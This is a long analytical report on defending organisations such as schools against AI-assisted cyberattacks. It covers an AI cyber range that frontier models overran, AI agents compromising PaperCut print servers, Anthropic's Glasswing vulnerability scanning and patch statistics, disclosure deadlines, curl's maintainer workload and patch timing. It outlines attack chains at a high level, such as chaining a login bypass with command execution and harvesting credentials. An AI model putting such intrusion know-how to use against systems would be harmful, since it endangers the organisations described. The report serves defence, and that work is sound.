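A sector body could get better evidence than any insurer. If it can afford to help 100 of its 400 schools each year, it can choose them by lottery and compare the schools that got help first with those still waiting. Serious breaches are so rare that comparing 400 schools would detect only a very large effect. The body should therefore also count more common outcomes, such as exposed services visible to an outside scan or test intrusions that reach an administrator's account.

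### Would good practice prevent nearly everything?

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, written for the NCSC, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) say that best practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen in AI-assisted attacks. This is a stronger claim than any of these datasets supports. If it is right, a sector has little need for defences designed specifically against AI attackers.

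The claim fits the cases that investigators have described publicly, in which agents used known flaws, exposed keys and old software. It also relies on hindsight. Once investigators know how an intrusion happened, they can nearly always name a measure that would have stopped it, but the victim would have needed every such measure in place beforehand. The agency's view also depends on which incidents it learns of. NCSC (2026) drew the lessons in its latest annual review from 337 incidents, which probably include few quiet intrusions. "Best practice" has no fixed meaning either. If it includes patching within hours and having no forgotten machines, very few organisations have ever achieved it.

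AISI's Zero Energy range looks like a counterexample. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range follows many best practices, but two OpenAI models still took it over in all 23 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

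The NCSC's claim and the range result are about different attackers. The agency described criminals and states as they were in autumn 2026, mostly using cheap models, while AISI tested some of the strongest models with their safeguards off. The range also had no defenders, and KBY Technologies points out that it was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some of Britain's company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials.

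The run times may be more useful to a defender than the success rate. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, although the fastest run took just over five. The PaperCut agents used a weaker model but needed only seven minutes at the American high school. The networks differ too much for a proper comparison, but the gap suggests that hardening delays a strong agent by hours even when it can't keep the agent out. A bank with staff on watch overnight can use that time, but a school on a Saturday can't unless somebody else is monitoring its network.

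Neither source shows how much less often an ordinary organisation suffers a breach after it adopts the baseline, which is what a sector body would most like to know. The NCSC has no count of the attacks that good practice stopped. AISI attacked one network in one configuration, so its result does not show which controls slowed the models and which made no difference. Repeating the test on the same range with one control removed at a time, and then with a defending team, would come much closer to an answer.

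Until somebody does that, the NCSC's claim seems a fair guide to the attackers of 2026 and a reason to spend first on basic security. The claim may not hold for long, because the agency expects open-weight models to reach a similar level of cyber ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies.

### A print server, measure by measure

If the school with the neglected print server had been on the PaperCut attacker's list, the agents would have combined two flaws, one that skips the login and one that lets an outsider run commands (The Hacker News, *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026). They would then have collected credentials stored on the server, mapped the school's accounts and tried to become domain administrator.

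Taking the print server off the public internet would have stopped all of this at the start. Staff who print from home would first connect to a virtual private network (VPN), a gateway that checks their password and a second factor before it passes on any traffic. A second factor on the print server's own login page would not have helped, because the first flaw let the attacker skip the login. The VPN would itself be exposed to the internet, and the same attacker had probed VPN products too, so somebody would have to keep it patched. But the school would have only one such machine to look after, and its maker would at least have designed it to face the internet.

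If the school had left the server open, least privilege would have been the next best defence. Some PaperCut victims had powerful credentials stored on the print server, often because an administrator had logged in there to fix something. A separate account that can manage only the print server leaves an intruder with very little to steal. The account is free to set up, but the technician has to remember to use it.

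Segmentation would have confined the agents further. A print server needs to reach printers, staff computers and the directory of accounts, but not the finance system or arbitrary internet addresses. Blocking unneeded outgoing connections would have hindered the tunnels that the attacker opened into victims' networks. Segmentation would not have blocked every route, because a server in a Windows domain has to connect to the domain controller, and some victims had left Windows flaws from 2021 unpatched. The school needed to install the five-year-old patches for those flaws as a fourth measure.

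Promptly patching PaperCut itself would have helped less reliably than any of these. eSentire's *PaperCut MF Zero-Day Intrusion* describes another intruder, who used the same two flaws to plant remote-control software through a doctored Copilot program. eSentire classes the flaws as zero-days, and a patching deadline can't protect a school from an attack that comes before the patch. Closing the server to the internet works in both cases, though it takes perhaps a day or two of a technician's time and brings some complaints from staff.

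### How baselines fail

A school can hold a security certificate and still be easy to break into. The simplest reason is paper compliance, in which the form describes better security than the network has. Self-assessment encourages this, especially now that so much can depend on passing. TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk* notes that an organisation without multi-factor login on every cloud service gets no second attempt within the certification cycle. About 50,000 organisations certify each year, far too many to inspect closely.

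An assessor can catch much of this by choosing what to look at. Under the April rules for Cyber Essentials Plus, if the first sample of devices fails, the assessor also tests a new random sample. Manx Tech Group's *Cyber Essentials 2026* presents this as a way to stop firms fixing only the machines that the assessor caught. The assessor should draw the sample from the network's own records, because a list that the school supplies will tend to contain its best machines. An assessor can learn more about backups by asking someone to restore a deleted file, and watching, than by reading any policy document. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) similarly suggests that senior leaders ask what the last incident rehearsal found.

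Forgotten assets are harder to catch because people can answer honestly and still leave them out. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA's account of a test attack on an American infrastructure operator, describes an example. The testers got in through a web shell, a small program that accepts commands over the internet, which another company had left behind after an earlier security assessment. An inventory written from memory would not have included it. An assessor should scan the organisation's internet addresses from outside and compare the results with the inventory. Domain registrations and old supplier invoices are also worth checking, since someone may still be paying for a server that nobody remembers.

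Assets can also be missed because they are outside the boundary of the assessment. According to *Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026*, an organisation that wants to exclude part of its IT from Cyber Essentials must explain why and prove that the part is separate from everything else. An assessor can test this by trying to reach the excluded machines from a computer inside the boundary. If one responds, it is not separate. A customer or regulator who relies on a certificate should check what it covers, since the neglected systems may be the ones left out.

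Some organisations rely on equipment that nobody can update, such as a hospital scanner whose maker has stopped supporting the software or a school's old heating controller. They usually know about it but have no money to replace it. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* includes such systems in its five urgent steps and advises organisations to upgrade, replace or carefully manage them. The NCSC is stricter about those that face the internet. It wants owners to replace or disconnect any they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside.

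An assessor can find these systems by comparing version numbers with the makers' end-of-support dates. It is more revealing to check whether each exception has an owner, an expiry date and a barrier isolating the system, and whether the expiry date has been extended before. An exception extended three times is effectively permanent. Even a diligent owner can only isolate a flawed product. In the report on its test attack, CISA argues that expecting operators to maintain sophisticated defensive skills "creates undue risk", and it wants manufacturers to take responsibility for the security of what they sell.

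## Finding flaws in shared software and getting them fixed

A product's maintainers can remove a flaw for all of its users at once, and AI has made it much easier to show them where the flaws are. The largest public attempt to do this is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. About 150 more joined in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source code, and most commercial products contain some. By 22 May, the model had identified 23,019 possible flaws in the scanned projects, and maintainers had patched fewer than 100.

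### Choosing what to scan

A sector body can start from its members' inventories, but these usually list products, not the components inside them. A school knows that it has a website and a print server, but probably not whether either contains curl, a free tool for transferring data. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says it has many billions of installations. Suppliers can provide a list of components, called a software bill of materials.

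Anthropic scans open-source projects for free, and its *OSS Scanner* explains how it selects them. It favours software that handles data from strangers and that many users or other projects depend on. For Glasswing, it mostly chose partners where it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A timetabling program that 400 schools share would not meet that threshold, so the schools' sector body would have to arrange the scan itself. Before paying for a scan, it should find out who would fix the flaws. If a component has no active maintainer, the money is better spent on hiring a maintainer or replacing the component.

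### From candidates to patches

A scan produces candidates, which are suspected flaws nobody has checked, and the model gives each a provisional severity. Staff at one of six outside security firms then try to trigger the flaw on their own copy of the software. If the flaw is real, they reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the figures for 22 May.

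| Step | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 26.9% of all candidates |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 | 28.2% of 6,202 |
| Real flaws among them | 1,587 | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of 1,752 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Not a subset of the 1,094 |
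| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 | 14.2% of 530 |

The 75 patches amount to 1.2% of the 6,202 serious candidates, mainly because nobody had yet checked 4,450 of them. Nine in ten of the checked candidates were real flaws, although reviewers lowered the severity of about three in ten of the real ones. Anthropic calculated that at these rates the full list would contain nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. This assumes that the firms checked a typical sample, which is doubtful if they started with the most convincing candidates.

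The 530 reports include up to 175 flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for raw findings. Excluding those, only about 355 confirmed flaws had reached a maintainer, roughly a third of the 1,094. Another 827 were waiting to be reported. (The numbers do not add up exactly because Anthropic used slightly different severity ratings here.) The process was therefore short of people well before anyone had to write a patch.

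Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in their usual 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Later figures help distinguish these explanations. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for all severities to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for November.

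| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The 90-day deadline had passed for every flaw in the May column by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by November. The true share is probably lower because some patches will have gone to later reports, although any fixes Anthropic missed would raise it. The deadline explains only part of the shortfall. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the November reports, so most of them were not ignoring Anthropic. In May the company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but the programme was too young for the average to include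 many slow patches.

Reporting is also still slow. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. A list of these unreported flaws would be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 and 629 measure different things. The lower number counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher one counts every patch that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of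 known vulnerabilities, which also suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck's broader complaint holds with either number, because Anthropic has been adding candidates far faster than maintainers can fix them.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

By November, the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but curl's developers accepted a much smaller share. In May, the developers spent hours on five findings from a Mythos scan that were labelled as confirmed, and accepted one, which was low severity. According to VulnCheck, by November they had accepted six of 34 published OSS Scanner reports as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine. The acceptance rate among decided cases was 24%.

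OSS Scanner sends its findings without human review, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest comes from different definitions of a valid finding. The firms count any bug that exists, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Maintainers want to know whether an attacker gains anything from it. If a crash happens only when the attacker already controls the command line, the bug is real but doesn't weaken security. A sector body estimating how much protection a scan will provide should use the maintainers' rate.

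Maintainers can filter out some of these reports with little effort by writing down what they regard as a vulnerability. In *Not a Security Issue*, Nesbitt ran AI-assisted scanners on curl and found that the scanners used the project's disclosure policy to label many results as ordinary bugs.

Severity ratings cause a similar problem. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nine in ten reports are rated high or critical, the rating doesn't help anyone decide what to read first. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainers when they disagree with its rating.

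### How long to keep a flaw secret

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes the details. The secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers who don't already know of it, and the deadline stops the maintainer from leaving it unfixed indefinitely. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

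Two major finders of flaws decided in November 2026 that a 90-day disclosure deadline was too long. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). Anthropic will move faster, allowing 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others from 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The main reason both give is that if one model can find a flaw, somebody else's model increasingly can too.

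The risk of keeping a flaw secret for longer depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. If they have a 0.05% chance of finding it on any given day, they have about a 4% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 1.5% chance within 30 days, so the longer period adds little risk. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, those figures become 60% and 26%.

Nobody has measured the chance that someone else will find a flaw while a report on it waits. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of its own findings that describe the same bug, so the 1,654 duplicates in its ledger are not evidence of rediscovery by other people, as VulnCheck takes them to be. VulnCheck offered better evidence in June, when it noted several entries in the ledger where a patch appears to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. It also described a case in which AISLE, a company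 that uses AI to find and repair flaws, had supplied a fix for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. These cases involve defenders because attackers rarely announce what they have found, but attackers can run similar tools.

Suppliers that Project Zero consulted worried about a sudden cut in the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Publishing a flaw before its patch exists reveals it to every attacker, including those who would never have found it. A short deadline could also push a team to fix a reported flaw ahead of a worse one with no deadline, or to give up on deadlines it can't meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in stages.

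The Glasswing figures support the suppliers' concern for volunteer projects. Maintainers had left most of the May reports unpatched after five months, so a strict 30-day rule would have made many exploitable flaws public before they were fixed. Anthropic's own record is consistent with this. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic had not published some serious flaws that were still unfixed after the old deadline. The company has now given their maintainers another 30 days. A 30-day limit seems reasonable for a supplier with paid staff, but it is likely to work for a volunteer project only if the report comes with a usable patch and someone to help test it.

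Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress, and sets a target of seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The company will negotiate a timetable for software that is slow to update, such as critical infrastructure. Zorz notes that Anthropic has stated no deadline for findings that skip human review, which made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November.

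Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch comes out. Project Zero used to withhold them for 30 days while users updated, but stopped because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full details. The PaperCut campaign supports Project Zero's view, since its agents went from a published patch to a real break-in within four hours. Withholding details may still slow less capable attackers, but it also deprives defenders of information they could use to spot an attack.

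Attackers may learn of a flaw in open-source software before the patch is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. A small correction to the code can be such a clue, because developers often discuss and test changes in public. Projects can reduce the risk by preparing fixes for serious flaws privately, then publishing the code change and the finished version at the same time.

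### The maintainers' workload

Most projects don't publish how many security reports they receive, but Stenberg has done so for curl. In September 2025 the project had a security team of seven and was getting three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). In October 2026 it received about ten a day for several days running, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. He estimates that each takes hours to days to assess. Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full time.

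Until early 2026 the main problem was false reports. Stenberg's slides dissect one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened, with an invented debugging session as proof. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February to discourage false ones. The quality of reports then improved sharply, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls AI reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". These take longer to handle because the team can dismiss an obvious fabrication in minutes but has to investigate a plausible bug.

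The extra work has made curl safer. Its release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026) rated one of them high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. The work has also worn people out. Stenberg wrote on his blog that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and that he might have to cut them. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need more time to design patches.

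Since 26 October, curl has responded by asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of past submissions were rated below high severity, so this removes most of the private work. Attackers can read the reports too, and a mistaken severity rating could expose a serious flaw. For an overloaded team, public reporting is probably still better than private reports that nobody gets to.

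Once curl's team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. AI can write a first draft, and Anthropic includes one with its reports where possible. Somebody still has to check that the steps that reproduced the flaw no longer work, that the rest of the program still works, and that the same mistake doesn't occur elsewhere in the code. Researchers got around PaperCut's first patch on the day it was released, which shows the risk of rushing. Some of the people now sending AI-written changes to curl don't seem to understand them, so the project has limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

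### What outside help has achieved

By August Anthropic had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* then announced a further $35 million in credits for using its models. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but not for a maintainer's time to review them. The six security firms have probably done more to reduce maintainers' workload, because they filter out false findings before a volunteer sees them. They had reviewed 17% of all candidates by November.

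Other help goes directly into fixing flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that the project, run by the IBM-owned software company Red Hat, had fixed that many by October. The total is in the same range as Glasswing's 629 patches, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws maintainers would have fixed anyway. After serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argued for sustained investment in shared software, because a burst of emergency fixes leaves the same few people responsible for the next burst.

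Careful checking before a report may matter more than the size of the donation. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted scanner that had produced 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. It checks each finding and attaches a reproducible proof. It averages eight reports per project, close to Glasswing's seven and a half, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain why maintainers fixed a much larger share of KIberblick's. KIberblick may have picked more responsive projects or easier bugs, and it reported these figures itself. A sector body could test the idea cheaply by paying for full checking and a draft patch in a random half of the projects it scans.

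### Open-source and proprietary software

A proprietary product belongs to a company that keeps its source code private. That changes who can take part in each step.

| | Open-source software | Proprietary software |
|---|---|---|
| Who can scan | Anyone, including attackers | The owner has the source code; outsiders have only the finished program |
| Who can fix | The maintainers, and any user able to change their own copy | Usually only the owner |
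| Who can conceal a flaw | Maintainers can skip the announcement, but the change to the code is public | The owner can fix it silently or leave it |

Keeping source code secret now protects software less than it used to. Happe and colleagues note that language models can convert a finished program back into readable source code, so attackers can study proprietary products too. They still need a copy of the program, so they cannot do this to software that runs only on the supplier's own servers.

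Companies can fix their own code quickly. Anthropic reports that in the first three weeks of its Claude Security product, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was fast because the firms were fixing their own code and didn't have to rely on volunteers or outside disclosure. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

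Paid maintainers seem to matter more for fixing flaws than keeping the source code secret. Firefox is open source, but its maker, Mozilla, pays staff to maintain it, and they fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version while testing the model. A sector that depends on an open-source component can get some of the same benefit by paying for a maintainer.

Results for proprietary software are much harder for outsiders to check. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own products in the first month, but Anthropic has given no total for how many they fixed. Counts of published vulnerabilities can't provide that total because they leave out undisclosed flaws, as Epoch AI notes of its own count for 21 organisations, including Microsoft and Cisco. Sector bodies that buy software for their members can ask suppliers to report, under contract, how many serious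 flaws they found, how many they fixed, and how long the fixes took.

### Whether finding flaws requires the strongest models

Some doubt that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as its launch suggested. Curl's Daniel Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing" after the model found one low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, according to Machine Herald's *curl's Daniel Stenberg Says Anthropic's Mythos Found One Low-Severity Bug* (2026). VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The others may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

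Earlier and cheaper models also find many flaws. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious ones in open-source libraries, as Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported. Happe and colleagues cite research in which small models, which people can run on their own hardware, gave competitive results in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Penetration testing is related to finding unknown flaws in source code, but it is a different task. Anthropic concedes that public models can find many flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and building exploits for them.

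Mozilla's experience supports Anthropic's claim. The 271 flaws in Firefox 150 were over ten times as many as the company had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, even though the earlier scan should have led to fixes for some of the easier ones. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and a fair test would give each model the same code and the same budget. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, did compare models on its own web-exploit benchmark and called Mythos Preview "a significant step up over all existing models". That benchmark measures exploitation, which matters more to an attacker than to someone trying to get flaws fixed.

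Several companies have scanned curl, so it offers the closest thing to a public comparison between them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, describes a week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI. SnipVote's *Six curl CVEs after OpenAI and Anthropic came back with zero* (2026) links to AISLE's account of its own results. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, covers the large batch that arrived in November.

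| Scan of curl | Claims | What curl's team accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 vulnerabilities | 1, low severity |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 confirmed within about a week |
| AISLE, reported in September | 6 vulnerabilities with CVE entries | 6, by AISLE's account |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities (44 low, 1 medium) and 23 ordinary bugs | 6 of the first 25 decided, all low |

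AISLE says in its headline that OpenAI and Anthropic found zero. Each of the earlier scans had produced one confirmed flaw, so the headline presumably refers to a narrower comparison. The scans also covered different versions of the code, and every fix left fewer easy flaws for the next tool to find. The table is poor evidence for ranking the companies, but it does show that code can still contain flaws when one tool finds only a few.

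Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

If the sceptics are right about cheap models, neither defenders nor attackers have to wait for access to the strongest ones, which strengthens the case for shorter deadlines. A sector body with a fixed budget should probably scan with a good public model and spend most of the money on people who check the findings and finish the patches. It gains little from a longer list of flaws while maintainers are still working through the existing one. A stronger model is worth paying extra for when it produces fewer false alarms or better patches, and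 the sector body can measure both on a few projects before committing to more.

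## Installing fixes before the flaws are exploited

Once a patch is out, attackers can use it to work out the flaw, as the PaperCut agents and exploit_agent did. If the new version rejects file names longer than 255 characters, for example, the old one probably mishandled them, and an attacker knows where to start. Software makers can't keep patches from attackers, because attackers can be customers too. A sector can only help its members install patches sooner, or keep attackers from reaching the flaw until then.

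### How fast attackers and defenders move

Some published figures are averages over many flaws, while others are times from a single case. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, cites an average from Google in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Heaton (2026) cites averages from the software-security firm Checkmarx and the telecoms company Verizon in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*. The single cases come from CJ Moses, a chief information security officer at Amazon, and from Akamai, which filters web traffic for its customers.

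| Interval | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to exploitation | Mean of minus 7 days (63 days in 2018) | Google's estimate in *M-Trends 2026*, cited by CERT-EU |
| Disclosure to exploitation | Median under 2 days (840 days in 2018) | Checkmarx's figures for exploitation in the wild, cited by Heaton |
| Disclosure to exploitation of React2Shell, a web software flaw, December 2025 | Hours | Amazon's threat-intelligence teams observed the attempts |
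| Patch to a surge in attacks on SessionReaper, a flaw in the web-shop software Magento, autumn 2025 | 43 days | Akamai's observation of attacks, which rose after somebody published an exploit |
| Patch to installation | Median of 43 days, up from 32 | Verizon's 2026 breach report, cited by Heaton |
| Patch to installation in large organisations | 30 to 60 days | CERT-EU's description of usual practice |

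CERT-EU concludes from Google's negative mean time from patch to exploitation that attackers typically exploit flaws before a patch exists. A mean can't show this, because one very early attack can make it negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 100 days before its patch, the mean is minus 7.3 days.

The averages for 2018 also differ by a factor of 13, so Google and Checkmarx must be counting different flaws or measuring from different starting points. Both series fall steeply, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace. But these averages cover only the flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority. A sector body should use them to plan for its worst flaws, not for every update.

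Verizon's median of 43 days to install a fix probably understates the delay. According to Heaton, the same report found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack, so the median presumably covers only completed fixes. A shop that took 43 days to patch SessionReaper would have finished on the day the exploit became public.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

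Two flaws in the web programming language PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Moses reports that someone tried to exploit them on 17 October 2026, four days before their public disclosure, while the few people who knew of them were keeping them secret. The request came through a commercial anonymisation network and reached a decoy system in MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network for recording attacks.

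Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, adds that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the information or whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system. More attempts arrived in the hours before the patch, and they varied enough that Amazon suspects several attackers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a second network of decoys, which recorded its first attempt about 16 hours before the patch. These decoys can't run an exploit. The evidence therefore shows that attackers tried to use the flaws before disclosure, but not that they broke into any system.

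The flaws had stayed secret for about ten weeks. Pearlman (2026) explains in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the attack in early August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the fix changed about 200 files. On 20 October, identifiers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. The next morning, another company released software packages that included the fix. All three leaks came after the attempt of 17 October, so somebody had either leaked the flaws earlier or found them independently. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a few maintainers already knew of the bug, and that AI then helped turn it into a working attack.

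After the patch came out on 21 October, attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands to millions within the day, according to Cloudflare figures that Riley cites. But by the next day, Wordfence, a security tool for WordPress sites, had recorded no confirmed break-ins on the more than five million sites it protects. On 26 October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria thought none of the public exploits worked, because the flaws were so hard to exploit.

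Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that CISA had confirmed real exploitation by 27 October. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes 24 compromised firewalls and attributes the campaign to hackers linked to China. The evidence from late October fits SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

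By December, people were debating whether the industry had overreacted (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The small number of known victims doesn't settle the question, because defenders could not know on the first day how hard the flaw would be to exploit, and their patching may have kept the number down. The case does show that the number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of harm. PaperCut's flaws got much less attention but led to break-ins at 395 organisations.

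### What faster patching can achieve

To compare faster patching with taking systems off the internet, suppose that 1,000 organisations run the same product, and that half patch it within m days, half of the rest within the next m days, and so on. The unpatched share after t days is then 2^(-t/m).

If a working exploit appears four days after the patch, 82% of organisations are still unpatched when the median time to patch is 14 days, and 25% when it is 2 days. Cutting the median from 14 days to 2 therefore protects about 570 more organisations in every 1,000. At the 43-day median that Verizon reports, 94% would still be unpatched.

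If the exploit appears after four hours, 94% of systems are still unpatched even when m is 2. An attacker on the internet can attack only internet-facing systems, so the table counts systems that are both unpatched and reachable.

| Half have patched after | Share facing the internet | Vulnerable and reachable, exploit at 4 days | Vulnerable and reachable, exploit at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 30% | 246 | 298 |
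| 2 days | 30% | 75 | 283 |
| 14 days | 10% | 82 | 99 |
| 2 days | 10% | 25 | 94 |

Cutting the median time to install the fix (m) from 14 days to two saves only about 15 organisations from the four-hour exploit. Cutting the share of internet-facing systems from 30% to 10% lowers the number of organisations it can reach from 283 to 94. To get the same result by patching alone, half of the organisations would have to install the fix within about two hours and 24 minutes.

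Faster patching still helps against attackers who arrive later. Two weeks after the patch, 150 of the 300 internet-facing systems would still be vulnerable in the slow sector, but only about two in the fast one. Patching speed makes no difference against an attack that comes before the patch, as the first PHP attempt did.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every organisation eventually patches. Some never do, and others run versions too old to get a patch. The formula also assumes that organisations patch internet-facing systems no sooner than the rest, although a sensible technician would start with them.

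### Deadlines and ranking

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a June 2026 directive to American federal agencies, sets the strictest binding deadline. It ranks flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives partial or total control. CISA answers the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so a small organisation that borrows the method only has to determine whether the affected system faces the internet.

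陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a report for the Taiwanese site iThome, describes the tiers in CISA's new vulnerability management rules. Agencies have three calendar days to patch the highest-risk vulnerabilities, or they can disable the affected system or disconnect it from the internet instead. They have 180 days, until 7 December, to adopt the whole scheme.

| Who sets it | Deadline | What it covers | Force |
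|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 3 days | Internet-facing systems with a known exploited flaw that attackers can automate or that gives total control | Binding on US civilian federal agencies |
| CISA | 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade | Lower-risk combinations | Binding on the same agencies |
| Cyber Essentials | 14 days | High-risk and critical updates | Condition of the certificate |
| Britain's NCSC | Hours | Internet-facing systems | Advice |
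| CERT-EU | Days, not weeks | Critical flaws on exposed systems | Advice |

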